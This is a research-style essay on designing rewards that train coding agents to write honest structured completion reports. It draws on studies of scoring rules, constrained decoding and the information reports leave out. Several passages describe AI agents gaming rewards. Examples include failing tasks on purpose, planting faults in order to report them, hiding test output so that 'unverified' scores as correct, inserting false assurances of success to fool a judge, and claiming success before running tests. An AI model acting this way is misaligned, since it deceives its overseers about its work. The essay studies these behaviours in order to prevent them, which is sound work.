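A proper scoring rule gives the agent a reason to forecast honestly, but not to attempt the task. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the outcome they predict. An honest attempt at the task has an expected total reward of $qR - kq(1-q)$, while an agent that fails on purpose and forecasts 0 earns exactly 0. Failing on purpose therefore earns more when $R < k(1-q)$. With $R = 1$, $k = 2$ and $q = 0.4$, an honest attempt earns $0.4 - 0.48 = -0.08$ on average, which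 is less than the 0 the agent would get by failing on purpose.

The agent never earns more by failing if $R \ge k$. The quick test gives the same result: if the agent states 0, a successful run earns $R - k$ and a failed run earns 0. The condition $R \ge a + b$ has the same form, since $a + b$ is the gap in the report reward between failure and success when the agent has reported failure. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove the result for a wide class of rules in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They also saw the effect in training. With $k = 2$, accuracy on the hard questions in one dataset fell from 21.0% to 9.6%, though on another dataset it hardly changed.

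*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses $R = k = 1$, exactly at the limit. Che and colleagues recommend a task weight strictly above $k$, because at equality an agent certain to fail gains nothing from a slight improvement.

The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is unsafe for any $R$. It gives a reward of $\ln p$ after a success and $\ln(1-p)$ after a failure, so the penalty for succeeding grows without limit as the stated probability $p$ approaches 0. Tan and colleagues found that the score becomes safe if $p$ must lie between 1/203 and 202/203 and the score is weighted by $1/\ln 202$, about 0.19.

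A probability field has two advantages over a status field. Readers can set their own thresholds after training, perhaps 0.95 for a change to the payment system and 0.6 for a change to the documentation. A probability field also avoids a failure that can occur when declining to answer is a separate choice. Che and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for wrong answers, and within ten steps it had almost stopped answering questions it could still get right. *KARL* (2026) also reports a collapse into abstention, although *TruthRL* kept a useful level of abstention with the same three-valued reward. A status field could collapse into "unverified" in a similar way, so that the agent would still do the task but its reports would carry no information.

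The disadvantage is that a checker can't mark a single stated probability true or false. An agent that gives a 0.6 probability of success and then fails may have been honest, and only many runs can show whether its probabilities are accurate. These studies also trained models to answer questions, not to report on long runs of tool calls. A reasonable compromise is to train a probability field and let the software convert it into a status for the reader.

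### Success that the tests cannot confirm

All of this assumes that the checker knows the outcome. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) distinguishes two errors in test-based rewards. In a false positive, broken work passes the tests, and in a false negative, correct work fails them. If the same tests are used to check the reported outcome status, each error affects both the task reward and the report reward. With $R = 5$, $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, a broken fix that passes earns 6 with the status "succeeded". A correct fix that fails a faulty test earns −3 with the same status, although the agent was right.

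The Qwen Team found that tasks no attempt solved were more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions. A developer should therefore inspect such tasks before penalizing agents for reporting success on them.

False positives are harder, because an agent that suspects a hidden fault loses by mentioning it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a closely related problem. A model judged whether a Python function was correct. The verdict "correct" earned a fixed payment without any check, while "buggy" paid only if the model also supplied an input on which the function failed. If the checker accepts such inputs with probability $p$, honesty pays when

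$$p \times (\text{payment for a confirmed fault}) > \text{payment for "correct"}.$$

One model's inputs were valid 73.5% of the time before this training, so the reward for a confirmed fault had to be at least 1.36 times as large to break even. But when the reward was about three times the break-even level, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

This solution doesn't transfer well to agents that report on their own work. Bottman and Oblomkov supplied the functions, but a coding agent writes its own code. If a confirmed fault earns more reward than a clean success, the agent can gain by planting a fault that the tests miss and then reporting it. For faults that the agent may have created, the safest choice is to give a confirmed fault the same reward as an unchallenged "succeeded", with no penalty when the checker rejects the evidence. The agent then gains nothing by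 hiding a fault or planting one. A higher reward is safe only for faults that the software can verify were in the starting version of the code.

The task reward must also not depend on the agent's admission. If reporting a hidden fault cancelled the $R$ earned on the tests, the agent would lose 5 points by being honest in this example, far more than the report reward could make up for. The developer should compute $R$ from the environment state before the software reads the report, and use the admission to improve the tests for later runs.

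### Weights, partial credit and blanks

A full report has many fields, and the simplest score is the share that are correct. The table compares the careless invoice report, which earns 0.67 for its files, 0 for its status and full marks otherwise, with one that has the right files and status but the wrong actions and tests:

| Scoring | Careless report | Report with wrong actions and tests |
|---|---|---|
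| Equal weights | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Weights of 0.4 for status, 0.3 for files, 0.2 for tests and 0.1 for actions | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| The same weights, with −3 for a wrong status | −0.70 | 0.70 |

If every field has equal weight, a more misleading report can score higher. Each field's weight should depend on how much an error in it would harm the reader, not on how easy the field is to check. Even then, easy fields can reward an agent for doing less, because an agent that changes no files can list its changes perfectly. This is another reason to keep the report reward small compared with $R$.

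The share of correct entries also works badly as a reward when most entries have the same value. Suppose a run meets nine of ten requirements. An agent that marks all ten as met is right 90% of the time without checking any of them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains a model to find mistaken steps in an agent's run. Its reward multiplies the share of correct steps that the model marks as correct by the share of mistaken steps that it marks as mistaken. In the example above, marking every requirement as met would score $1 \times 0 = 0$, while finding the unmet requirement but wrongly marking one of the others as unmet would score $8/9 \times 1 \approx 0.89$. The product is 0 until the model finds at least one mistake, which gives it nothing to learn from early on, so the paper gives the product a weight of 0.7 and adds 0.3 for a correct overall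 verdict.

If the report reward covers each requirement separately, the task reward must too. Suppose the task reward is all-or-nothing and the invoice agent already knows that it has broken the refunds, so it has lost $R$ whatever it does next. If there is a 0.6 chance that it fixed the invoice, its best honest entry is "unverified", which earns 0. But it can earn 1 by undoing the fix and reporting "not met". No value of $R$ prevents this, because the agent has already lost it. Giving each requirement its own share of the task reward solves the problem, provided each share is large enough that meeting the requirement always earns more than failing it.

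For lists such as changed files, the designer must decide whether a missing entry is worse than an invented one. If a correct entry earns $a$, an invented one costs $b$ and a missing one costs $m$, the agent should include an entry when its chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{b}{a+b+m}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the limit is 0.75 if there is no penalty for omissions and 0.5 if the penalty is 2. An agent 60% sure it had changed `test_invoice.py` would leave the file out in the first case and list it in the second.

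The penalty $m$ works only when the checker has the true list. The checker has no such list for `doubts`, and rewarding each entry would encourage the agent to invent doubts. The checker can use the log to refute entries in `checks_not_made`, but rewarding every true entry would encourage the agent to list a thousand tests that nobody expected it to run. It is better to penalize refuted entries and give no reward for the others. The agent's safest response is then to leave the field blank, and penalties for false claims can generally push an agent toward saying less.

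Rewarding an agent directly for leaving fields blank can teach it to skip fields it could have filled. The tutorial on reward design describes how Shopify's assistant, Sidekick, learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks. *Abstain-R1* (2026) addresses this by making the reward depend on whether the question has an answer. If it has none, "I don't know" earns 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model also gives the right reason. If the question is answerable, the same response receives a penalty of 1.

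A report can use this structure for "unverified", with a small reward when the log contains no relevant check and a little more when the agent correctly names the missing check. The rewards need to be lower than in *Abstain-R1*. If "unverified" with a good reason received 1, the same as a correct definite status, the limits would move to 1 and 0 and the agent would never do better by choosing a definite status. A total of 0.3 would put the limits at 0.825 and 0.175. *TIAR* varies the reward with difficulty, from 1 when every attempt in the group fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. In a report, this would reward "unverified" as much as an honest "failed" on the hardest tasks, where a reader most needs to know that the work failed.

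### One run, three reports

A developer can test a reward before using it in training. Yang and colleagues propose keeping the record of a run fixed and scoring three reports of it: an overstated one, a faithful one and an over-hedged one. All three should get the same task credit, because the work is the same, but different report scores. They include the over-hedged report because a reward only for avoiding false claims favors leaving things out. They have not yet tried the method in training.

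Their tooltip case, in which the agent had updated only six of the seven places it claimed, gives a worked example. The overstated report marks all seven as updated. The faithful one marks six as updated and the seventh as not updated. The over-hedged one marks all seven as "unverified". Suppose the task reward gives equal credit for each place. The table scores each report in three ways, averaged over the seven entries:

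| Report | Task credit | Share of correct entries | Only a penalty of 3 per false entry | +1 correct, −3 wrong, 0 unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 0.86 | 0.86 | −0.43 | 0.43 |
| Faithful | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Over-hedged | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for false entries gives the faithful report and the over-hedged one the same score, so an agent trained on it could learn to withdraw every claim. The share of correct entries ranks the reports sensibly but lowers the overstated report's score by only 0.14. The three-valued rule lowers it by 0.57 but still ranks the overstated report above the over-hedged one, because six of its seven entries are correct, which is above the 0.75 limit. A developer who would rather have no claims than one false claim in seven needs a $b$ above 6.

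If the task credit differs between the three reports, the report is influencing the task grader. This can easily happen when a model judges the work, and the developer should fix it before adding any report reward.

The plugin that passed its test with a mock client but hung in the real program shows why one run is not enough. Suppose the report has one entry for starting with the mock client and one for starting in the real program. The overstated report marks both as met and scores $(1 - 3)/2 = -1$, while the faithful report marks the first as met and the second as "unverified" and scores 0.5. But if the plugin had happened to work in the real program, the overstated report would have scored 1 and beaten the faithful one, even though the agent had the same evidence.

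The developer should therefore run the test for both outcomes, with the plugin working and with it broken. If an unchecked "met" outscores the faithful report when the plugin happens to work, the checker can count any "met" as wrong when the log contains no check that could support it. The overstated report then scores −1 in both cases, and the faithful report scores 0.5.

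## Running the training without harming the work

The same model does the task and writes the report, so training that improves the reports can also change how it does the task. For example, the agent might learn to attempt less because a short run is easier to describe. The order of training below should limit that risk, though some steps are better supported than others.

| Step | What happens | Support |
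|---|---|---|
| Examples | The model learns to reproduce correct reports on finished runs | Common practice in training agents |
| Format | Software enforces the schema while the model writes | Direct experiments |
| Work, then report | The agent finishes the task, reasons freely and then fills in the fields | Experiments on single questions, not on reports |
| Separate credit | The task reward trains the work and the report reward trains the report | Argument only, and the closest experiment did it differently |

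### Why examples come first

Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that already appears in some attempts. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEGO-RL*, a paper on a system for training coding agents, that a group of attempts with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update, because every reward equals the group's average. If every attempt in a group ends in an unreadable report, or every one falsely claims success, the model learns nothing from them. A supervised stage avoids this problem. The developer collects finished runs, attaches a correct report to each, and trains the model to reproduce those reports.

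Other agent training starts in a similar way. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) describes a terminal agent trained on examples before any reinforcement learning. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) did the same with coding agents that predict the result of each action before taking it. Neither design tested whether the examples were necessary.

The example reports should come from the checker wherever possible. Ge and colleagues had a strong model solve the tasks and predict its own results, then used a program to rewrite the predictions to match the logs. The program changed 59,212 labels for test results and 17,407 for whether a command ran cleanly. Without these corrections, the training data would have taught the model's mistakes.

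Training examples for reports also need to include failed runs. Ge and colleagues kept only successful runs, 12,500 of them on 6,729 repository tasks, which makes sense for teaching an agent to code. But nearly all reports on those runs would have the status "succeeded", and a model trained on them would learn to report success. A developer can include failed runs with honest reports and train only on the report text, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the failed work. This argument is based on how supervised training works, not on a tested result.

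The later tasks must also be hard enough to produce failures. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if models always finish the work during training, the reward can't separate finishing from claiming to have finished. An agent could then file perfect reports throughout training without ever practicing how to report unfinished work.

### Validity without training

Developers have trained models to write valid JSON by reinforcement learning, and it works fairly well. Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-STRUCT*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 250 steps to write recipes as JSON. The reward had parts for the required field names, formatting, whether a program could read the output, overlap with the correct content, and length. The table compares the result with two alternatives on the same model:

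| Method | Valid JSON | Structural accuracy | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 72.1% | 65.4% | 80.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Constrained decoding | 100.0% | 99.8% | 79.5% |

Hu and Wu observed that the model learned syntax before content, and they describe this order as spontaneous. But their reward weighted validity and structure more heavily than content, so the order was partly built into the reward.

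Other work from 2025 also found that training improves format more easily than content. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* found that a reward based only on whether the output was valid was too sparse to learn from, because one misplaced character makes the whole output invalid. It used a validator that gives partial credit instead. *Think Inside the JSON* scored the contents of the fields separately from the markers that divide reasoning from answer. In *SO-Bench*, a benchmark for extracting structured data from images, reinforcement learning made a small model's output fit the schema much more often but only slightly improved the accuracy of the fields. The reward was field accuracy, reduced by a fifth when the output broke the schema.

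Constrained decoding makes most of that effort unnecessary. Before the model chooses each token, the software works out the set $A$ of tokens that could still lead to a valid document. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in A} p(s)} \quad \text{if } t \in A, \qquad p'(t) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

Suppose the model has reached `outcome_status` and, without the schema, would write "mostly done" with probability 0.70, "succeeded" with 0.20, "partly_succeeded" with 0.06, "unverified" with 0.03 and "failed" with 0.01. (For simplicity, each phrase is a single token here.) The schema doesn't allow "mostly done", so the other four probabilities are divided by their total, 0.30. This raises "succeeded" to 0.67, so the agent will probably file a valid report that claims more than it would have said in its own words. Training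 has to correct that choice, and a reward for validity can't do so because the report is already valid.

Reinforcement learning scored 84.5% for content, against 79.5% for constrained decoding. This doesn't necessarily mean that constrained decoding harms accuracy, because the reinforcement learning directly rewarded overlap with the correct content, which is part of the accuracy score. A developer can also use both methods, rewarding only the content while the software enforces the format. Hu and Wu found constrained decoding up to six times slower, but that matters little for a closing report, which is much shorter than the agent's run.

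This combination can fail if the training software doesn't calculate each token's probability under the same conditions as when the model wrote it, a requirement Du and colleagues stress. If the software blocked some tokens during writing, the trainer has to block the same ones when it recalculates the probabilities. Otherwise it would assign the choice of "succeeded" above a probability of 0.20 when it was really 0.67.

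### Does a fixed format make models reason worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter formats did more harm. Later studies have separated two possible causes. Asking for a format gives the model a second task, and constrained decoding limits which tokens it can generate.

Asking for structured output seems to affect accuracy more than enforcing it with constrained decoding. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models in four formats on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and open-ended writing. Most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) lost accuracy when they had to produce structured output, with or without constrained decoding. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that decoding should do no harm if the prompt asks for the same format that the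 software enforces, because it then excludes only invalid answers. With matched prompts, constrained decoding consistently beat unconstrained output in its tests. Reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning in plain text, so these results don't fully answer the original complaint about structured output.

Researchers disagree more about the strongest models. *The Format Tax* found almost no loss in recent closed models, which are available only through their companies' services. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) argues that the tests were too easy for those models. It found that Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 percentage points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The comparison was with a prose prompt carrying the same information, so longer instructions do not explain the loss. By this account, a format does little harm until the problem takes up nearly all of the model's ability.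 *The Constraint Tax* (2026) makes a similar argument about models with fewer than three billion parameters, which may need to write out intermediate steps that a schema has no place for and can end up with a "wrong answer, valid schema".

Reasoning freely first removes most of the loss, but not necessarily all of it. In *The Format Tax*, open-weight models recovered most of their accuracy when they reasoned before producing the structured output, either in an extended thinking phase or by writing a normal answer and reformatting it in a second pass. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) did this in a single pass, with a trigger token that switches on the constraint after free reasoning. The trigger sometimes appeared too soon and cut the reasoning short. Using only the end-of-text token as the trigger fixed this. Every output was then valid, with 5 to 20 extra tokens, and accuracy was generally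 better than with ordinary constrained decoding. The results of the second-pass method depended heavily on the prompt or model that did the reformatting.

This supports writing the structured report after the work, so the agent can read files, make plans and change its mind without fitting any of it into a schema. When the agent stops, the software sends the schema, lets it reason briefly in free text, and then begins constrained decoding. The agent should fill in the fields itself, because a separate model that reformats its prose could introduce new errors.

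The order of the fields may matter too. A model writes them in sequence, so an agent that fills in `outcome_status` first must commit to a status before going through the requirements. Placing the status after the requirements and doubts makes it more like a conclusion drawn from them. *Constrained Decoding* mentions a related remedy from earlier research, a field for reasoning inside the JSON.

These studies gave a model one question and asked for one answer. A completion report depends more on remembering a long run than on solving a new problem, so the loss from formatting may be smaller. It could also be larger if the model has to keep a hundred steps in mind while it writes, and only a test on real reports would settle this.

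Another reason to ask for the report last is that the facts can change until the work ends. The five agents that Ghosh caught making premature claims had written their reports before running the tests. The software should therefore save the files, run the hidden tests in a fresh environment and finalize the task reward before it asks for the report. After that, the agent should not be able to edit anything.

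### Keeping the report reward away from the work

One score normally covers the whole run, so adding a reward for the report to that score would reinforce or discourage the work as well as the report.

Suppose four attempts at a hard task all fail and earn no task reward. One agent gave up after reading a file, so it had almost nothing to describe and its report earned 1.0. The other three made serious attempts but left some details out of their reports, which earned 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so everything in the first run, including the decision to give up, gets a weight of +0.5, while everything in the other three, including any useful debugging, gets a negative weight.

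The developer can avoid this by splitting each run into the work $w_i$ and the report. The software keeps the finished run fixed and asks the agent to write $M$ different reports on it, $z_{i1}, \ldots, z_{iM}$. With $R_i$ for the task reward and $\rho_{ij}$ for the reward of each report, the update becomes proportional to

$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_i \mid Q) \; + \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sum_j (\rho_{ij} - \bar{\rho}_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_{ij} \mid Q, w_i).$$

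Here $\bar{R}$ is the average task reward of all attempts, and $\bar{\rho}_i$ is the average reward of the reports on run $i$. In the example, all four task rewards are 0, so the work gets no weight. If the agent that gave up files three honest reports with a reward of 1 each and one false claim of success with a reward of −3, the average is 0. The honest reports then get a weight of +1 each and the false one gets −3. The training discourages the false claim but neither encourages nor discourages giving up.

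Under this arrangement, the task reward also no longer applies to the closing message, so success doesn't make boastful endings more likely. Each report is scored only against other reports on the same run, as in the fixed-record comparison that Yang and colleagues propose for evaluation. Generating more reports takes little extra compute because they require no tool calls.

This approach has two drawbacks. First, the same weights produce both the work and the report, so training on the report can still change the work indirectly. Some software can also add a small penalty when the model drifts from its state at the end of the supervised stage, as Ge and colleagues did, but this limits the drift without ruling out harm. Second, the agent no longer has a reason to run an extra test so that it can file a definite status. If the developer wants more testing, the task reward has to include it.

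Some agent software shortens the conversation as it grows, so by the end of a long run the agent may no longer see its early steps. A report reward would then penalize the agent for forgetting what the software removed. The developer can give the agent a searchable copy of the log, or leave the entries about those steps out of the score. Du and colleagues give zero weight to runs that fail because of broken infrastructure. A report should also get zero weight if the crash damaged the log that the checker needs.

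### ANTE: predictions that execution checks

ANTE is the nearest published training to this design. Its agents fill in a few fixed fields, and a program scores them, but they do so before each action instead of after the run. Ge and colleagues worked with software repositories and with tasks in a command-line terminal. On repository tasks, each step goes as follows:

1. The agent reasons in ordinary text, then writes a small JSON block and a tool call. The block contains a one-sentence summary, a prediction and a decision to "trust" the prediction or "abstain".
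2. The prediction has two values. One is whether the check that the action runs will pass, fail or give no result, and the other is whether the command will run without an error.
3. The software executes the action, and a program reads both true values from the output.
4. Training makes the true values more likely at that point in the text. The prediction learns from this correction and not from a reward.
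5. If the check passed or failed, the decision earns 0.05 for trusting a correct prediction and loses 0.0625 for trusting a wrong one. Abstaining costs 0.02. A correct prediction of a crash earns nothing.
6. At the end, the run earns 1 if hidden tests accept the work, with a small adjustment for format and length.

Trusting a prediction has a positive expected reward when the chance of being right is above $0.0625/(0.05+0.0625)$, or about 56%. Because abstaining has a negative reward, an agent does better to trust its prediction when that chance is above about 38%. The arithmetic is the same as for "unverified", with a negative reward for abstaining.

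The reinforcement learning used eight attempts per task. For each step, the software adds the run's task credit to an adjustment for the decision rewards from that step onward. It calculates the adjustment by comparing the step with others in the same group of attempts where the agent made the same prediction. The credit goes to the agent's reasoning and action as well as its decision. ANTE therefore does the opposite of the separation described above, because rewards for accuracy about the work can also influence how the agent does it.

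During reinforcement learning, the share of correct predictions about checks rose from 44% to 69% for the largest model, Qwen3-32B. The agent also trusted its predictions twice as often, and the ones it trusted became more accurate. Its predictions of whether a whole run had solved the task were right 73.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a separate 32-billion-parameter model trained to judge this, or 63.2% when that model could see the correct solution. The agent solved 57.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, so if those runs came from that benchmark, always predicting success would have been right about 57% of the time.

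The agents also got better at the work. These are the shares of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all after reinforcement learning:

| Agent | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra fields | 24.4% | 41.8% | 51.0% |
| One-sentence memory of past steps | 25.2% | 43.4% | 52.4% |
| Predictions, without decision rewards or step credit | 25.4% | 43.6% | 54.2% |
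| Full ANTE | 27.2% | 46.2% | 57.2% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% with ANTE and 18.0% without the extra fields. The comparisons are fair in that the agents in the table learned from the same example runs, with the fields added or removed. But the published error margins come from evaluating one trained model three times, so they do not show how much the results would vary if Ge and colleagues repeated the training. The smallest differences, at 7B, may not be real.

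The memory row is relevant to completion reports because the agents in that row had to keep describing what had happened. They did slightly better than agents with no extra fields, which is mild evidence that a short structured record doesn't have to harm the work.

ANTE's larger gains probably would not carry over to a report written afterwards. An agent that predicts an edit will break a test may choose a different edit, whereas a closing report comes too late to change anything in that run. The agent also cannot yet look up what it is predicting, but the result of a finished test is already in the log, so a wrong prediction may be an honest error while a report that misstates a logged result is false.

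The terminal tasks come closer to an outcome status. One of the predicted values in these tasks is whether the hidden test will accept the finished work, and the program scores the decision attached to it once, after the last step. "Abstain" then works much like "unverified". The agent learned to write the summary, the part most like a prose report, only from the examples. Reinforcement learning gave it no training signal for the summary because, as Ge and colleagues put it, "nothing checks a summary". ANTE therefore offers no evidence about whether a report reward would make an agent mention a skipped step or a rewritten test.

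An agent can make "unverified" accurate in a completion report by hiding the output of a test. Ge and colleagues guarded against the same loophole in predictions of "no result", which an agent can always make true by disguising its test command so that the program cannot read the outcome. They never rewarded that prediction, and they counted a trusted prediction of it as wrong if the check did produce a result. The checker should look for test commands with filtered or missing output before it gives any credit for "unverified".

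### What remains untested

Few tests have been published, and none of those described here trains agents on the full report, with an outcome status, checked facts and the agent's own disclosures. The JSON studies trained models to extract or generate content, and ANTE trained predictions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *HACKTRACE* that strong penalties based on a "self-report" score sharply reduced a coding model's shortcuts, while weak ones did not. But a classifier computes that score from the model's internal activity after a fixed question about truthfulness and a fixed answer of "Yes", and doesn't use anything the model writes about its work.

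Yang and colleagues list the effect of claim-level feedback on task progress as an open question, and they warn that an agent may learn to evade an imperfect detector. In Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model simulates an agent's environment, the simulator learned to insert assurances of success that raised its scores from a judge model without making it more accurate. An exact checker for the typed fields is harder to exploit this way, but a judge that scores `doubts` or `notes` would be vulnerable to the same problem.

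A developer who tries the training can copy ANTE's matched comparison. Two copies of one supervised checkpoint train on the same tasks with the same number of attempts, one on the task reward alone and the other on the task reward plus the separate report reward. Both copies then attempt held-out tasks. If the second copy solves fewer of them, makes fewer serious attempts or runs fewer tests, the report training is changing the work even though the report reward was never applied to the work directly. Repeating both runs with different random seeds would show whether a difference of two or three points is larger than the normal variation in training.

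## Measuring what the fields leave out

A checker examines only what the report contains, so it cannot measure omissions such as the rewritten test, which the four-field invoice report had no place for. One way to measure omissions is to ask questions about the run and count how many a reader can answer from the report alone.

### Two readers, the same questions

The developer, or more often a language model, picks out facts from the log and turns each into a question with a reference answer. One reader answers the questions using only the report, another answers them using the whole log, and a grader marks both sets of answers. The reader with the log is included to catch bad questions, because a question that nobody could answer even with the full log does not show a fault in the report. The gap between the two scores measures how much the report omits.

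Here are four questions about the invoice run, each of which a reader of the log could answer:

| Question | Four-field report | Prose message | Fifteen-field report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the wrong total? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What did the agent change in the invoice test, and why? | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| How many tests failed the first time? | No | No | Yes |
| Which test still fails? | Yes | Partly | Yes |
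| Score, with half credit for "partly" | 38% | 63% | 100% |

The fifteen-field report does so well because its designer already knew the run. A fair test needs runs that the designer has not seen.

The method is also likely to miss facts that the log does not record, such as the fact that the shop now refunds too much, because the model writes its questions from the log. To cover such facts, the developer has to draw some questions from the environment state too.

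### What readers recovered

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, built a benchmark called CTXGAP on this method, using 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In each session, the user told the agent to investigate without editing, then fix the issue, then run tests and report the result, and finally assess the remaining risk. After each stage, the researchers tested what a reader could learn from everything the agent had reported to the user so far.

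A language model, HY4-preview, extracted the facts, wrote the questions and reference answers, answered as the readers and did most of the grading. It skipped facts it rated as trivial. The researchers dropped questions that the reader with the full record always got wrong and questions that a reader could fully answer from the task description, leaving 4,799 of 4,855. Each question's score was the average of three attempts, each graded 1, 0.5 or 0. If a category had $N$ eligible facts at a checkpoint and the model wrote questions about $n$ of them, each question got a weight of $N/n$, so a category with few questions still counted in proportion to its facts.

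| What the reader saw | Mean length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| Structured summary only | 3,015 | 45.2% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Full terminal text | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record without the agent's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The terminal text is what a user could scroll back through, and it may shorten long outputs. Someone who read all of it would score 19 points below a reader of the full record. The agents scored 93.6% when the researchers put the questions to copies of their sessions, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the gap between the reports and the record.

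The gap also remained when the fix worked. Hidden tests confirmed the fix in 30 of the 37 tasks, and at the end of those sessions, readers of the reports scored 57.1%, compared with 91.9% for readers of the full record.

One session gives an example of such a gap. The agent was changing how Django checks that a login is still valid. Its analysis found that the code could call a new fallback method that some websites' custom user classes would lack. This could happen after a site changed its secret key or, much more ordinarily, when a user changed a password and then opened the site on another device. The site would then return a server error (HTTP 500) instead of logging the user out. The agent's reports never conveyed the password-change trigger, even though the user had asked for an assessment of the remaining risk. In three attempts, the reader with the reports gave one wrong answer and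 twice did not know, while the reader with the full record was right every time. Xu and colleagues add that this does not prove a human supervisor would have made a wrong decision, but anyone about to release the change would probably want to know.

### How far to trust the scores

Because one model did nearly every job, the scores could reflect its bias toward small details. To test this, Xu and colleagues rebuilt the whole measurement with another model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, and got a gap of 39.8 points between the reports and the full record, against 40.7 originally. Two people also graded 810 answers, and their grades gave a gap of 40.5 points, against 41.0 from the model's grades on the same questions. On a small set of 74 questions that two models agreed did not depend on exact names or commands, the gap was still 36.9 points.

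The 37 tasks were not a random sample and leaned toward easy ones. Over all 76 tasks the researchers collected, the gap was 43.8 points. The percentages will differ for other agents and kinds of work, but a gap of roughly this size seems well supported for coding agents that report in prose.

In a part of the study with 36 runs, the method's core measurement used about 57 million tokens, nearly six times as many as the agents used to do the work (both counts exclude text reread from a cache). So a developer would probably use the method on a sample of runs before and after changing the schema, not on every run.

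### What structured summaries added

Readers got 45.2% from a structured summary alone and 52.0% from the ordinary reports, which were more than twice as long. The latest report, which is closer in length to the summary, gave them only 23.9%, probably because it mostly answered the user's latest request, while a summary can cover the whole session. The comparison with the latest report is more encouraging for a developer choosing the form of a single closing report.

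Xu and colleagues then kept the ordinary reports and added a summary to each. They tested this on 30 tasks they had not used to design the summaries, so the starting figure is 51.2% instead of 52.0%. They separately scored the facts that a reader could not infer from the original reports, and that score starts near zero by design.

| What the reader saw | Facts not inferable from the reports | All questions | Median length added, in characters |
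|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 1.7% | 51.2% | None |
| Plus a free-text summary | 3.1% | 51.8% | 1,573 |
| Plus a structured summary | 28.1% | 59.7% | 3,184 |
| Plus a targeted summary, kept short | 11.0% | 56.4% | 1,461 |
| Plus a targeted summary | 60.2% | 68.6% | 5,694 |

The targeted summaries had to focus on four categories: failures, facts, progress and the state of the environment. The researchers chose these categories because, on 46 other tasks, they accounted for most of what readers could neither find nor infer. A few targeted summaries are missing, so the rows for these summaries cover slightly fewer checkpoints.

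The structured summary's advantage in the table may come from its length. It was twice as long as the free-text summary, and the longest summary scored best. When the researchers cut the targeted summary to about the length of the free-text one, its score on the hard facts fell from 60.2% to 11.0%. In a further experiment, they rewrote the whole report from the full record at about its original length. On that set of checkpoints, which they scored differently, the original reports scored 67.2%, an ordinary rewrite 75.5% and a targeted rewrite 75.7%, so naming the categories made no detectable difference at equal length.

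A fixed set of headings therefore seems to help mostly by getting the agent to write more and cover matters it would otherwise skip. That is still useful, because an agent asked only for a summary adds almost no new facts, as the second row shows.

Xu and colleagues got the summaries by prompting models, without training them for the task, so the results don't show how agents would report if they were rewarded for it, or whether the reward would itself cause omissions. They also didn't use a program to compare the summaries with the log. The score measures only whether a reader can answer the questions, so an invented entry doesn't lower it unless a question touches that entry. A developer should use this score alongside the exact checker.

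### Mentioned, but not enough

What counts as leaving something out? Two annotators independently examined 195 facts that the agents had known and readers had failed to recover from the reports. They judged whether the report referred to each fact at all, and whether it gave enough detail for a full answer. Xu and colleagues weighted the results to represent the whole gap:

| Status of the fact in the report | Annotator A | Annotator B |
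|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Mentioned but insufficient | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Sufficient, but the reader still missed it | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Uncertain | 0% | 3.4% |

The margin of error on the second row includes 50% for both annotators, so it is safer to call this the largest group than a majority.

In another Django session, the agent wrote two test scripts. One imitated the database program psql and printed the settings it received, and the other ran Django's database command with and without a password. The report mentioned a test with a fake psql, but no reader of the report could say which scripts the agent had created and what each did. Perhaps nobody needed to know the scripts' names, and Xu and colleagues concede that not every detail matters to an engineering decision.

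The same thing can happen in a typed report. Suppose the agent with the login change had written "possible compatibility issue with custom user models" under `doubts`. The entry would be true, and a program would find the field filled in. But the reader could not tell that an ordinary password change is enough to crash a page, and might reasonably assume the problem was rare and could wait. A schema can specify what kind of fact goes into a field, but how much detail the reader needs depends on the decision they have to make, which the schema's designer does not know.

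Xu and colleagues added another mention of each of 99 facts of this kind, and the readers' scores did not improve (the change was −0.2 points). Adding evidence from the session's log raised scores by 18.9 points over the added mention. That figure overstates the benefit, because the search for evidence used the question and its reference answer, and some of the added text nearly contained the answer. Without the eleven closest matches, the gain was 13.8 points. A checker should therefore not give credit for a mention as if it were an explanation.

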